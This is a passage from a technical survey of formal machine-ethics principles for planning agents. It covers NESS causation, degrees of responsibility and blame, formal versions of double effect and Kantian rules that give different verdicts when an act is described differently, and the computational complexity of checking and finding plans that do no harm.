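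Closing switch 2, closing switch 3 and turning on the source are all NESS causes, because both switches were closed when the current began to flow. Sarmiento and colleagues considered counting only switch 2, which closed earlier, but decided that the intuition for doing so is about responsibility rather than causation. They also reject Batusov and Soutchanski's earlier definition, which counts the initial closing of switch 1 as a cause even though that switch was open when the shock came.

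### Do-no-harm and a rule against being a cause

Sarmiento and colleagues don't apply ethical principles to the factories, but the verdicts follow from the definitions. Do-no-harm tests a plan by deleting actions to see whether a harm disappears. A rule could instead forbid any plan in which an action is a NESS cause of a harm. The table is based on the assumptions that the village's loss of water has a negative label and that anything another operator does is an exogenous event.

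| Plan | Do-no-harm | Rule against being a NESS cause |
|---|---|---|
| Launch speakers; someone else launches medicines later | permissible | impermissible |
| Launch medicines; someone else launched speakers earlier | permissible | permissible |
| Launch either product; someone else launches the other at the same time | permissible | impermissible |
| Launch both, at the same time or one after the other | impermissible | impermissible |

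If the factories have different operators, the deletion test can remove only the launch in the plan being tested. The other launch still cuts off the water, so do-no-harm permits each operator's plan. If one operator runs both factories, the test can remove both launches. The village then keeps its water, so do-no-harm forbids the plan. A company could therefore turn a forbidden plan into two permitted ones by selling one of its factories. Testing every subset of actions solves the overdetermination problem within one agent's plan, but not across several agents.

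If each operator's program treats the other's launch as given, do-no-harm permits both launches. The village then loses its water even though both operators followed the rule. In the simultaneous version, the rule against being a NESS cause avoids this by forbidding both launches.

This rule forbids the medicine launch even though staying idle would not save the village's water and would leave k patients without medicine. In the preemption version it permits the same launch, but only because the operator started late, not because medicines save lives. Do-no-harm seems better suited to an operator who is deciding what to do and knows the other factory will launch regardless, while the NESS test is better suited to finding out afterwards whose actions produced the harm.

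The choice of account also affects rules that weigh benefits against costs. Suppose the medicines are worth 50 and the loss of water −200. On the NESS account, launching the medicines at the same time as the speaker has a total of 50 − 200 = −150, so the benefits-against-costs rule forbids it. If the medicines were launched a few hours later, the total would be 50, because the loss of water would no longer be a consequence of that launch. On the but-for account, the total is 50 at either time.

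### Can not shooting cause a death?

In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) accepts the idea behind the NESS test but argues that it finds too many causes. He imagines two assassins aiming at the same victim. If the faster one shoots, the victim collapses and the slower one's bullet misses. Suppose the faster assassin doesn't shoot, and the slower one's bullet kills the victim.

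The slower assassin's shot and the absence of the faster bullet were together sufficient for the slower bullet to hit, and the absence was a necessary part of that set. The other assassin caused the absence by not shooting. By the NESS test, the assassin who didn't shoot therefore caused the death, a conclusion Beckers calls absurd.

His counterfactual NESS test adds the condition that the agent must have had an alternative that would not have caused the outcome along the same causal path or part of it. Not shooting leads to the death through the absence of the faster bullet and then the slower bullet. It fails the condition because shooting would also have caused the death, along a path that runs through only some of the same variables. Shooting passes because not shooting leads to the death only by the longer path.

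The objection applies less directly to Sarmiento and colleagues' version. In their action language, only events can be causes, and not shooting isn't an event, so the program would trace the missing bullet back to the starting state. The problem could return if a modeller added omissions as events, as Berreby and colleagues do.

Beckers also objects to the Halpern–Pearl definition. In one example, a prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C shoots. A loads the gun, B doesn't shoot, and C does. A's loading the gun is clearly not a cause of the death. But if C shoots only because B doesn't, the current definition makes A's loading part of a cause, although that gun never fired. Both versions of the NESS test avoid this, because loading the gun could contribute only to a set that also included B's shot.

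### From cause to responsibility and blame

Even a correct list of causes doesn't settle who is to blame. Wright divides a legal inquiry into three stages. A court first identifies conduct that could make someone liable, such as negligence. It then asks whether that conduct contributed to the injury, and finally considers whether other causes reduce or remove the liability. Only the second stage is purely factual. For the factories, the other two might depend on whether a discharge was authorised or on the value of what each factory makes.

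Several researchers have tried to formalise parts of this wider judgment. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, replace the yes-or-no question with a degree. If an event is a cause, its degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1),

where k is now the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the event. If the event is not a cause, the degree is 0. When a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one vote could decide the election, so each voter's degree is 1/6. When the result is 6–5, each winning vote has a degree of 1.

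We treat the broken treatment plant as a fixed background condition. In the simultaneous version, each launch has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because the harm would depend on either launch if the other factory stayed idle. With ten factories, each launch would have a degree of 1/10. In the preemption version, the medicine launch has a degree of 0. The speaker launch has a degree of 1 if we may hold fixed the fact that the medicine wastewater did not take the lake above the threshold, and 1/2 if we may not. Chockler and Halpern discuss the same choice for two children who throw rocks at a bottle, and they suggest that 1/2 captures something important.

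People's judgments of responsibility seem to fit Chockler and Halpern's model better than a simple counterfactual one. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a triangle-counting game, and Chockler and Halpern's model better predicted how participants assigned responsibility.

Responsibility in this sense does not depend on what the agent knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define the degree of blame as the degree of responsibility averaged over the situations the agent considers possible before acting. In a firing squad of ten, only one marksman has live bullets, and nobody knows which. His degree of responsibility for the death is 1 and the others' is 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

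Suppose the medicine operator is certain that the speaker factory will launch at the same time, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the treatment plant is broken. The operator's degree of blame is then 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05. But the plant has been out of order since the start of the month, and a lawyer could argue that the operator should have checked. The degree of blame is 1/2 relative to what the operator should have known.

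### Making a difference to the risk

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blameworthiness by how much an act raises the probability of the harm compared with an alternative. They reduce the result if the alternative would have been costly, since we don't usually blame Bob for failing to give up his own life to save Tom. For an act a and an alternative a′, the degree is

max(0, P(harm | a) − P(harm | a′)) × (N − extra cost of a′) / N,

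where a larger N gives less importance to cost. The agent's overall degree is the highest value for any alternative.

If the speaker operator thinks there is an 80% chance that the medicine factory will pollute the lake anyway, launching raises the probability of harm from 0.8 to 1, so the operator's degree of blameworthiness is 0.2. If staying idle costs 5 units more than launching and N is 10, the degree falls to 0.1. If both operators are certain that the other will launch, neither is blameworthy.

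Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find a similar result disconcerting for fishermen who together exhaust a fish stock. They suggest assessing the group as a single agent, but leave open how to divide the blame among its members. Treated as one agent, the two operators have a degree of blameworthiness of 1 before any reduction for cost. The do-no-harm principle gives a similar result when one operator owns both factories.

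Beckers solves this by also considering the probability that the agent causes the harm. In his definition, an agent who caused an outcome is responsible for it if another action would have made the outcome less likely. The agent is also responsible if another action would have left the outcome equally likely but made the agent less likely to cause it. Two operators who both launch, each certain that the other will, are therefore both responsible, because each could have avoided being a cause.

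He gives priority to the probability of the outcome because an agent can sometimes avoid causing a harm by making that harm more likely. In his example, a bomb will explode if either of two switches is on. An assassin thinks there is a 60% chance that someone else will turn on the other switch. Because of how the detonators work, turning on his own switch makes the explosion certain but gives him only a 40% chance of causing it, while leaving his switch off gives him a 60% chance of causing it. If the assassin followed a rule of only minimising his chance of causing the explosion, he would turn his switch on.

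Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility as the increase in the probability of the outcome plus α times any increase in the probability of causing it. The table applies the three approaches to the speaker operator in the simultaneous version, with α = 0.5 and no costs.

| Measure | 80% sure that the other factory will pollute | Certain that it will |
|---|---|---|
| Chockler and Halpern, responsibility | 0.5 | 0.5 |
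| Chockler and Halpern, blame | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, blameworthiness | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 | 0 |
| Beckers, responsibility | 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7 | 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |

None of these numbers depends on whether the operator wanted the village to lose its water. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention separately. Roughly, an agent intends to affect an outcome if she would no longer prefer the act if it had no effect on that outcome. The speaker operator would launch even if the water were safe, and so does not intend the village to lose its water. This definition derives intentions from the agent's preferences, whereas HERA's modeller has to list them by hand.

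Motives can also be overdetermined. Louis plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead. If the bomb could not affect Rufus, he would still plant it to kill Sibella, and vice versa, so a simple test that considers each death separately would imply that he intended neither. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid this result by considering both deaths together, much as the do-no-harm test deletes both launches.

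### Anticipating responsibility before acting

A planner needs to check before it acts whether a plan could make it responsible for a harm. *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2023) defines three kinds of responsibility for plans carried out alongside other agents' plans. Each requires that the outcome was not inevitable.

- **Active:** the agent's actions guarantee the outcome, whatever the others do.
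- **Passive:** the agent could have prevented the outcome, given what the others did.
- **Contributive:** the agent belongs to a group whose actions guarantee the outcome, and the actions of the rest of the group would not.

They illustrate the need for contributive responsibility with three men who push a car off a cliff when two would be enough. No man's push guarantees the fall, and no man could have prevented it alone, so only contributive responsibility applies. In the factory case, each launch by itself guarantees the loss of water, so both operators are actively and contributively responsible, but neither is passively responsible.

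The verdicts are the same in the preemption version, even for the medicine operator, whose launch is not a NESS cause. This is because these definitions depend on what an agent's actions would guarantee, not on which chain of events produced the harm.

Parker and colleagues take the agent's knowledge into account: an agent is actively responsible only if the outcome is certain from every starting state the agent considers possible. A medicine operator who thinks the treatment plant may be working does not meet this condition.

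An agent *anticipates* responsibility if its plan would make it responsible in at least one possible situation. Parker and colleagues prove that if every agent chooses a plan without anticipated passive responsibility for a harm, the harm will not occur unless it was inevitable, even if the agents don't communicate. The speaker operator anticipates passive responsibility if it plans to launch, because the medicine factory might stay idle, and the medicine operator is in the same position. If both avoid anticipated passive responsibility, both stay idle and the village keeps its water.

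This is a cautious way to plan. The model has no probabilities and treats every plan of the other agents as possible, so an operator must stay idle even when the other factory is almost certain to launch. By the same definitions, a medicine operator who stays idle is actively responsible for k patients going without their medicine. Parker and colleagues leave for future work how to compare plans by responsibility for several outcomes.

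## Does the verdict survive a change of formula or of description?

Three research groups have turned the principle of double effect into a formal rule, and their rules give different verdicts in some simple cases even when the facts and their values stay the same. A single rule can also give opposite verdicts on two descriptions of the same act.

### Three formulas for double effect

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, use a logic with operators for what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do. An action passes if it is not forbidden, the agent intends at least one good effect and no bad one, no bad effect is a means to a good one, and the good outweighs the bad by more than a chosen threshold. They think the agent should also wish it did not have to act, but leave this condition out of the formal version because it requires difficult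 counterfactual reasoning.

| | Berreby and colleagues (2017) | Lindner and colleagues (2019) | Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harm is a means if | it causes something good | part of the goal fails without it | a good effect fails without the people and things the harm involves |
| Good effects that count | any | only goal facts | any |
| Rule about intention | none apart from the rule on means | no goal fact may be bad | the agent must intend something good and nothing bad |
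| What goes on the scales | events the action causes | all facts in the final state | facts the action starts or ends, at every time step up to a horizon |
| The total must be | at least 0 | above 0 | above the threshold |

The next table applies these rules to six cases. Most of the verdicts follow from the definitions and do not appear in the papers. The verdicts depend on the assumptions that none of the acts is bad in itself and that the Paris program records saving people as an event the act causes.

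| | Berreby and colleagues | Lindner and colleagues | Govindarajulu and Bringsjord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch case: pull | permissible | permissible | permissible |
| Switch case with an unrelated fact worth −10 | permissible | **impermissible** | permissible |
| Switch case with one person on each track | **permissible** | impermissible | impermissible |
| Drug that causes a rash and then a cure | permissible | permissible | **impermissible** |
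| Treatment Gamma, when the goal is only the 20 direct cures | impermissible | **permissible** | impermissible |
| Car that hits a dog it wanted to kill, to spare a person | **permissible** | impermissible | impermissible |

Like the ten deaths elsewhere, the unrelated fact makes the plan fail under the Freiburg rule, because the final state is worth −6. The other two rules exclude the fact because pulling the lever did not cause it, so their total is still −1 + 5 = 4. With one person on each track, the total is 0, and the plan passes only under the rule of Berreby and colleagues.

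The rash example shows a weakness in Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test for whether a bad effect is a means to a good one. They remove every statement that names a person or thing involved in the bad effect, then check whether the good effect still follows. (As printed, their formula keeps exactly the statements it should remove, but the text makes the intention clear.) The rash and the cure involve the same patient, so removing the statements that name the patient means the cure no longer follows, and the rash counts as a means to it. They acknowledge that the definition becomes less intuitive when two effects involve the same objects.

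Gamma is the treatment from the medical case in which 30 patients recover only because they receive organs from 30 who died. If the doctor's goal includes only the 20 patients whom the drug cures directly, the deaths are not a means to that goal, and the Freiburg rule permits the treatment. The other two rules forbid it because the deaths are a means to something good, whether or not that good is part of the doctor's goal.

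Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that each have to hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one of them has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so. Their rule permits only the action of the car without that intention. The Freiburg rule gives the same result if the modeller adds the dog's death to the goal of the car that intends it. Berreby and colleagues' rule cannot distinguish the cars, because it treats intending a harm as the same thing as using it as a means, and the dog's death is not the means of saving the person.

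Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's method of weighing good and bad also has a problem in their own trolley simulation, which has two people on the main track. They give each death a value of −1 and everything else 0, and set the threshold at 0.5. Pulling the switch kills one person, so it contributes −1 at every time step. The total can exceed 0.5 only if the two prevented deaths count as bad facts that the action ended, although neither person had died.

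Adding up values over time also makes the result depend on the horizon. An action with a net benefit of 0.2 per step would fail over two steps, with a total of 0.4, but pass over three, with 0.6. This example runs counter to Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's claim that a longer horizon makes the doctrine stronger.

### Harm brought back, repaired or merely allowed

Weld and Etzioni's two constraints, "dont-disturb" for every step and "restore" for the end of the plan, express much the same idea as the Freiburg do-no-harm principle. But they use the initial state as their reference point, whereas the Freiburg principle compares the plan with reduced versions of itself. The verdicts below follow from the definitions, assuming the agent could have avoided every harm except the last.

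| | dont-disturb | restore | Freiburg do-no-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm present at the start, removed, then brought back | permissible | permissible | impermissible |
| Harm caused, then repaired | impermissible | permissible | permissible |
| Harm that is itself the goal | impermissible | permissible | impermissible |
| Harm that happens whatever the agent does | impermissible | impermissible | permissible |

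The robot that pumps out a flooded basement and then floods it again fails the Freiburg principle but passes both of Weld and Etzioni's constraints, because the basement had no dryness to protect at the start. Weld and Etzioni deliberately chose the starting state as the reference point. If a user wants certain files protected from being read, the agent must not make any more of them readable, but it does not have to protect one that was already readable. Because dont-disturb constraints protect only what was true at the start, no set of them can be inconsistent.

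The formula for "restore" is stricter than Weld and Etzioni's explanation. They say the agent should carry out an order even if the only way to do so leaves a file uncompressed. But the formula allows this only if the goal itself entails that the file is uncompressed, not if that is an unavoidable by-product of achieving the goal.

The last row of the table goes beyond what the constraints were designed for, since Weld and Etzioni assume that the agent is the only cause of change, and a runaway trolley violates this assumption. Applied literally, dont-disturb forbids waiting, because the five were alive at the start, and it forbids pulling the lever, because the one man was also alive then. The Asimovian principle also forbids both options, but it would allow a death that nobody could have prevented. Weld and Etzioni list the static-world assumption among those that later work needs to weaken.

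### Rules named after Kant

Kant stated his basic moral principle, the categorical imperative, in several formulas, so two "Kantian" programs may start from different ones. Berreby and colleagues start from the formula that forbids treating people merely as means, as do Lindner and Bentzen (2018) in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*.

Berreby and colleagues forbid an action if it causes any event that involves people and is not the action's aim. Lindner and Bentzen extend HERA's models with a list of the people concerned and a record of which actions and consequences affect each person, for better or worse. An action treats someone as an end if at least one of its goals affects that person positively and none affects them negatively. It is permissible if it treats as an end everyone it treats as a means. They give two readings of "treats as a means":

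- **Reading 1:** the person is affected by something that helps to bring about the goal.
- **Reading 2:** the person is affected by any direct consequence of the action.

The table's verdicts for Berreby and colleagues follow from their definition if the modeller records the loss of the leg as an event.

| | Berreby and colleagues | Reading 1 | Reading 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling the lever to save the five | impermissible | permissible | impermissible |
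| Giving Alice flowers only to please Celia | impermissible | impermissible | impermissible |
| Amputating one's own leg to survive | impermissible | permissible | permissible |
| Letting Alice drown | permissible | permissible | permissible |

The man on the sidetrack dies, but his death does not help to save the five, so only Reading 2 counts him as a means. Bob's gift of flowers harms nobody, but he still acts wrongly because he makes Alice happy only to please Celia. He can put this right by making Alice's happiness one of his goals too. Lindner and Bentzen point out that utilitarianism and double effect would permit the gift in any case. They also contrast the amputation with double effect, which never allows a bad means to a good end.

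Lindner and Bentzen add a separate "meritorious principle" to condemn letting Alice drown, which requires the agent to choose, from the permissible actions, one whose goals benefit the most people. But a small change to the description would also make Reading 2 condemn it. In their description, Alice drowns if there has been an accident and Bob does not rescue her. Bob can only rescue her or refrain, so a modeller could replace "Bob does not rescue her" with "Bob refrains" without changing the situations in which the description is true.

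The causal test, however, switches off one variable at a time. With the original sentence, switching off "refrain" does not switch on "rescue", so Alice still drowns and refraining is not a cause of her death. With the other sentence, switching off "refrain" saves her, so refraining is a cause of her death and Reading 2 forbids it.

Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, starts from Kant's universal-law formula instead and represents a maxim as circumstances, an act and a goal. A maxim is forbidden if the act would no longer achieve the goal if everyone followed the maxim. Falsely promising to repay a loan fails this test because lenders would stop lending.

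Singh does not apply the test to the trolley cases. Pulling the lever seems to pass, since it would still save the five if every bystander did it. Pushing the man also seems to pass, unless large men would respond to the practice by avoiding bridges. The rules about treating people as means all forbid the push, so two of Kant's formulas may give opposite answers about it.

Singh also ran three formalisations of the universal-law formula through eight tests, such as whether obligations can contradict each other and whether the system can prohibit killing. Singh's version passed all eight, a 1976 version by Moshe Kroy passed two, and the underlying logic alone passed none. Singh used the same tests while developing the system, so its perfect score is unsurprising.

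The result of a universal-law test depends heavily on how the agent words the maxim. Singh's example, "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money", passes, presumably because so few people have that name that the lie would still work. Singh concedes that the program cannot tell which circumstances are morally relevant. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* leaves circumstances out of the maxim to avoid this problem, but the act can also be redescribed. The paper gives the example of describing a murder as destroying a collection of cells, which is true but leaves out what matters morally.

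The verdict can depend on how the act is described. In one example, a murderer comes to the door and asks where his intended victim is. Critics of Kant say that lying to him fails Kant's test, because if everyone lied to murderers, murderers would stop believing them. Singh follows the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who replies that the murderer must be hiding his purpose, so the act is really lying to a liar. Singh's program classifies the lie as permissible under this description. Korsgaard accepts that her argument does not cover a murderer who openly announces what he wants.

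### Redescribing the push

Lindner and colleagues assume that pushing someone is bad in itself and label it −1. Berreby and colleagues, in 2015, accepted that pushing someone off a bridge is wrong but argued that pushing in itself is not, unlike stealing or lying. In Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's simulation, the push fails only the condition on means, so they do not treat it as forbidden in itself either.

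A modeller can also split the fact "dead on the track" in two, so that the man's body stops the trolley whether or not he dies. The table shows the Freiburg verdicts on pushing when a modeller changes the label, splits the fact, or does both.

| | Original | Label changed to 0 | Body and death separate | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | impermissible | **permissible** | impermissible | **permissible** |
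| Utilitarian | permissible | permissible | permissible | permissible |
| Do-no-harm | impermissible | impermissible | impermissible | impermissible |
| Asimovian | impermissible | impermissible | impermissible | impermissible |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | impermissible | impermissible | **permissible** | **permissible** |
| Double effect | impermissible | impermissible | impermissible | **permissible** |

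Neither change alone is enough to satisfy double effect. With both, the push is neutral, the man's death is a side effect, and the final state is still worth 4, so double effect permits the push. This is awkward for a principle that philosophers often use to explain why pushing is wrong.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test for a means would still reject the push after the split, because the test removes the man and not just his death, leaving nothing to stop the trolley. This same feature gives the wrong answer about the rash, but the more intuitive answer here.

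The values assigned to outcomes can also change the verdict, even when the ranking of the outcomes stays the same. Suppose a modeller gives each death −1 and survival 0, as Govindarajulu and Bringsjord do. In the switch case, pulling then leads to a state worth −1, and waiting leads to one worth −5. The utilitarian principle still permits only pulling, but the Freiburg version of double effect now forbids pulling, because the five men's survival no longer counts as a good goal and the total is below zero.

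### Redescribing the lever

Writing the man's death as a direct effect of pulling the lever, the shortcut that Sarmiento and colleagues criticise, can make the act bad by construction. How much this affects the verdict depends on the rule. In the Paris framework, an act that involves people is bad in itself if one of its own effects violates a right. If the modeller writes the death as an effect of pulling, the program infers that pulling is bad, and double effect forbids it. If pulling only diverts the trolley and a later collision kills the man, the program does not infer this, so the verdict depends on how many steps the modeller writes between the lever and the death.

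The same happens to doing nothing if the modeller writes it as an action that kills the five. Such changes in description affect the Freiburg rules less, because an act's label does not depend on its effects. If pulling keeps its label of 0, all six Freiburg verdicts stay the same even when the death is a direct effect of the pull.

Suppose the victim in Sarmiento and colleagues' hitman example is the man on the sidetrack. A do-no-harm rule that compared only the first and last states would forbid the pull, because he is alive in the first and dead in the last. The Freiburg deletion test permits the pull, because he would be dead even without it. The pull now passes even the Asimovian principle, because nothing the bystander could do would save him.

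### Attributing a verdict to a theory

In the Freiburg system, deontology forbids pushing the man only because Lindner and colleagues labelled the push −1. More accurately, the system rejects plans containing acts its designers consider bad, and they consider pushing bad.

Utilitarian verdicts can also depend on the description, although the changes to the push did not affect them. Berreby and colleagues' act utilitarianism adds up the values of only the events that an action causes, and their 2017 framework has no relation for events that an action prevents, although their 2015 program had one. Suppose waiting causes nothing, so its total is 0. If the modeller records only the death that pulling causes, pulling has a total of −1, and act utilitarianism permits waiting and forbids pulling. If the modeller adds the rescue of the five as an event that pulling causes, the total rises to 4 and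 both verdicts reverse. The Freiburg utilitarian principle compares final states, so it permits pulling either way.

Berreby and colleagues describe their deontological rules as "just one of many possible translations" of the philosophical principles. Anyone who reports a verdict from such a system therefore needs to give the formula, the labels and the encoding of events as well as the theory's name. The verdict that double effect permits pulling the lever and forbids pushing the man has broader support, because three groups reached it with different formulas and encodings. But their agreement is weaker than it looks, because each group knew in advance which answer the principle was supposed to give.

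## How hard is it to check a plan, or to find one that passes?

Once a modeller has chosen the description, the labels and the formula, a program has to compute the verdict. In the trolley cases this takes almost no computation, because the agent has one action and only two outcomes need comparing. For longer plans, the six Freiburg principles differ greatly in how much computation a check can take.

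### How computer scientists measure difficulty

A program runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. Doubling n makes n² four times as large. An exponential such as 2ⁿ doubles every time n grows by one, so it soon becomes more steps than any computer can carry out.

The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) describes NP as problems that are easy to check once someone has solved them, such as Sudoku. If the answer to "does this Sudoku have a solution?" is yes, a completed grid proves it. For problems in co-NP, a "no" answer has a short proof. For example, a completed grid proves that the answer to "is this Sudoku impossible?" is no.

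PSPACE contains the problems a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and co-NP, since a program can try the possible proofs one after another, reusing the same memory.

A problem is complete for one of these classes if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method for one complete problem would therefore give a polynomial-time method for every problem in the class. Nobody has found such a method for a co-NP-complete or PSPACE-complete problem, or proved that none exists.

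### The cost of checking each principle

Lindner and colleagues proved how hard it is, in the worst case, to decide whether a given plan is permissible.

| Principle | Difficulty | What the check involves |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | polynomial time | reading the label of each action once |
| Do-no-harm | co-NP-complete | leaving out every possible subset of the plan's actions |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | co-NP-complete | deleting each harmful effect from every subset of the actions that have it |
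| Double effect | co-NP-complete | the same deletions, plus four quick conditions |
| Utilitarian | PSPACE-complete | searching all reachable states for a better one |
| Asimovian | PSPACE-complete | searching all other plans, for each harm, for one that avoids it |

A plan with 20 actions has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 versions, counting the complete plan and every way of leaving actions out. At a millisecond each, checking the plan under do-no-harm could take about 17 minutes. With 40 actions, it could take almost 35 years.

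When a plan has a harmful outcome, it is easier to justify calling it impermissible than permissible. The program can show that the plan is impermissible by naming one harm and the actions to leave out, and anyone can then run the shorter plan to check that the harm is gone. To show that the plan is permissible, the program has to rule out every such shorter plan, and no short proof is known that works in all cases.

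The simpler do-no-harm test from the paper on robot explanations avoids this search, but as a result it permits the lever pull in the Freiburg description.

Checking for instrumental harm is often easier than the worst case suggests. The program deletes one harmful effect at a time, so only the actions with that effect matter. If three of the 20 actions have it, the program has eight versions to run.

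The utilitarian and Asimovian checks can be hard even when the plan is short, because they depend on everything else the agent could do. A description with 30 true-or-false variables has more than a billion possible states. A better plan might pass through a large share of them, so even after someone found it, it might be too long to write down or check quickly.

The proof that checking a plan against the utilitarian principle is PSPACE-hard uses a plan with a single action. Lindner and colleagues start from any planning problem and add two facts, g₁ and g₂, each worth 1 when true. Everything else is worth 0. One new action can make g₁ true at any time, and another can make g₂ true only after the agent has reached the original goal. The plan being checked makes g₁ true and stops, so its final state is worth 1. A state worth 2 is reachable if and only if the original problem has a solution.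 Checking this one-step plan therefore requires determining whether an arbitrary planning problem has a solution, which is a PSPACE-complete problem.

The Asimovian proof is similar. It labels failure to reach the goal as a harm. If the goal doesn't hold at the start, doing nothing is then impermissible exactly when some plan would reach the goal.

Double effect is in a lower complexity class than utilitarianism, even though it has five conditions and utilitarianism has only one. This is because none of the five conditions compares the plan with the agent's other options.

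### Turning a logic puzzle into a plan

To prove that do-no-harm is hard to check, Lindner and colleagues translate 3-SAT into it. 3-SAT is a standard NP-complete problem about a formula made of clauses, each of which joins three statements or their negations with "or". The question is whether some choice of true and false for the statements makes every clause true. A small example is

(x or y or z) and (not x or not y or not z).

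The translation produces a plan with four kinds of action, in this order:

1. For each statement, an action makes it true. All statements are false at the start.
2. For each clause, an action records whether the clause is now true.
3. An action G achieves the agent's goal and, if every clause is true, also makes a fact b true.
4. An action B makes b false.

The only nonzero label is −1, for b being false. We can think of b as "the basement is dry". Then G pumps out the water if all the clauses are true, and B floods the basement. The basement is flooded at the start and at the end. The plan fails do-no-harm if leaving out some of its actions would result in a dry basement.

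For the example formula, the plan has seven actions and 128 versions. Five of them show how the test works.

| Actions left out | x, y, z | Are both clauses true? | Basement at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | true, true, true | no | flooded |
| B | true, true, true | no | flooded |
| the action for x | false, true, true | yes | flooded again by B |
| B and the action for x | false, true, true | yes | dry |
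| B and the actions for x, y and z | false, false, false | no | flooded |

The program must leave out both B and the right statement actions, and each choice of statement actions corresponds to one way of making the statements true or false. Only six of the 128 versions end with a dry basement. In general, the plan is impermissible if and only if the formula has a solution, so a fast check for do-no-harm would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

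In the printed proof, G mistakenly makes b false when every clause is true. Nothing could then make b true, so the harm would be unavoidable and the plan would always pass. The argument works only if G makes b true, as above. The workshop version by Lindner and colleagues has the same mistake. Both versions also conclude that impermissibility is "co-NP-hard", but the translation shows that it is NP-hard. Permissibility is therefore co-NP-hard, so the theorem itself is correct.

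With a small change, the proof also works for double effect. Lindner and colleagues give the goal a value of 2, so the agent has a good goal and the final state is worth 2 − 1 = 1, which satisfies the condition on the balance of good and bad. For the rule on means, their program deletes effects instead of actions, and exogenous events set the statements.

The hard case depends on do-no-harm counting a harm that was already present at the start. Limarga and colleagues' No New Harm principle doesn't count such harms and would permit this plan immediately, so the proof doesn't show that No New Harm is equally hard to check.

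In October 2026, OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time (Fortnow and Gasarch 2026, *Computational Complexity*). According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, a computer check in the proof language Lean confirmed the disproof, but the new algorithm for 3-SAT still takes more than polynomial time, so P versus NP remains open. The results above therefore still hold, but the hypothesis no longer supports the lower bounds on running time that assumed it.

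### Searching for plans that do no harm

A planner that has to produce a permissible plan could generate plans one by one and check each of them. Benninger compared this approach with several that steer the search away from harm. They all build on A*, a standard search method that extends the most promising partial plan first. A* ranks each candidate n by the cost of its actions so far, g(n), plus an estimate of the remaining cost, h(n). Benninger added a penalty:

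f(n) = g(n) + ω · m(n) + h(n),

where m(n) is the number of harms that leaving out some of the actions so far would have avoided, and ω determines how much they count. If different omissions avoid different numbers of harms, m(n) is the largest of these numbers.

The search postpones harmful candidates but doesn't discard them, because do-no-harm permits harm that the agent later repairs. One more action may make a failing partial plan permissible. The program always applies the full do-no-harm test before returning a complete plan.

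Benninger tried five versions on four Sokoban puzzles with trains and a cat. The cat dies if the player or a crate moves onto its square. In the first puzzle, the player has to push a crate onto the railway track to get past, and can prevent a crash by pushing it one square further. The second has a cat and an unavoidable crash. In the third, the shortest route kills the cat, and a harmless solution takes more than four times as many actions. The fourth adds an unavoidable crash at the first time step to the third.

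The times below are in seconds, for searches without an informative estimate of the remaining cost. Benninger stopped each run after an hour.

| | Puzzle 1 | Puzzle 2 | Puzzle 3 | Puzzle 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary A*, ignoring harm | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Test all subsets for every candidate | 0.571 | 4.400 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 |
| The same, but stop at the first avoidable harm | 0.009 | 3.523 | 0.321 | over 3,600 |
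| Reuse stored results from shorter candidates | 9.314 | 8.143 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 |
| Count every harm, avoidable or not | 0.008 | 0.037 | 0.168 | 744 |
| No penalty; test complete plans only | 0.002 | 0.035 | 0.216 | 851 |
| *Actions in the shortest plan* | 8 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| *Actions in the permissible plan found* | 10 | 9 | 22 | 22 |

The two methods that take the least computation did best on the hardest puzzle. Counting every harm is inaccurate there because it penalizes almost every candidate for the unavoidable crash, but the penalty is the same for all of them, so their order doesn't change. Testing only complete plans works well because most bad plans fail immediately. The program first tries the version in which nothing is done, and if the cat survives that, the plan has failed. In the fourth puzzle, this method tested 4,674 complete plans and had to check every subset only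 for the last one.

Benninger's version was usually slower because it had no early stop and didn't skip candidates without any harm. Reusing stored results should have saved work, since extending a candidate by one action then takes only one more step from each stored state.

The third and fourth puzzles show that the program spends its time trying subsets of a solution's actions. Their solutions have the same length, but the third puzzle's solution ends without harm, so the program can approve it without trying any subsets. In the fourth, the program has to try 4,194,304 subsets to establish that the crash was unavoidable. The second puzzle also has an unavoidable crash, but its solution has only nine actions and therefore 512 subsets.

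A better check could probably avoid most of this work. The crash in the fourth puzzle happens at the first time step and nothing can undo it, so leaving out later actions makes no difference. Unless P equals NP, co-NP-completeness rules out a method that is fast in every case, but it doesn't rule out a shortcut like this one.

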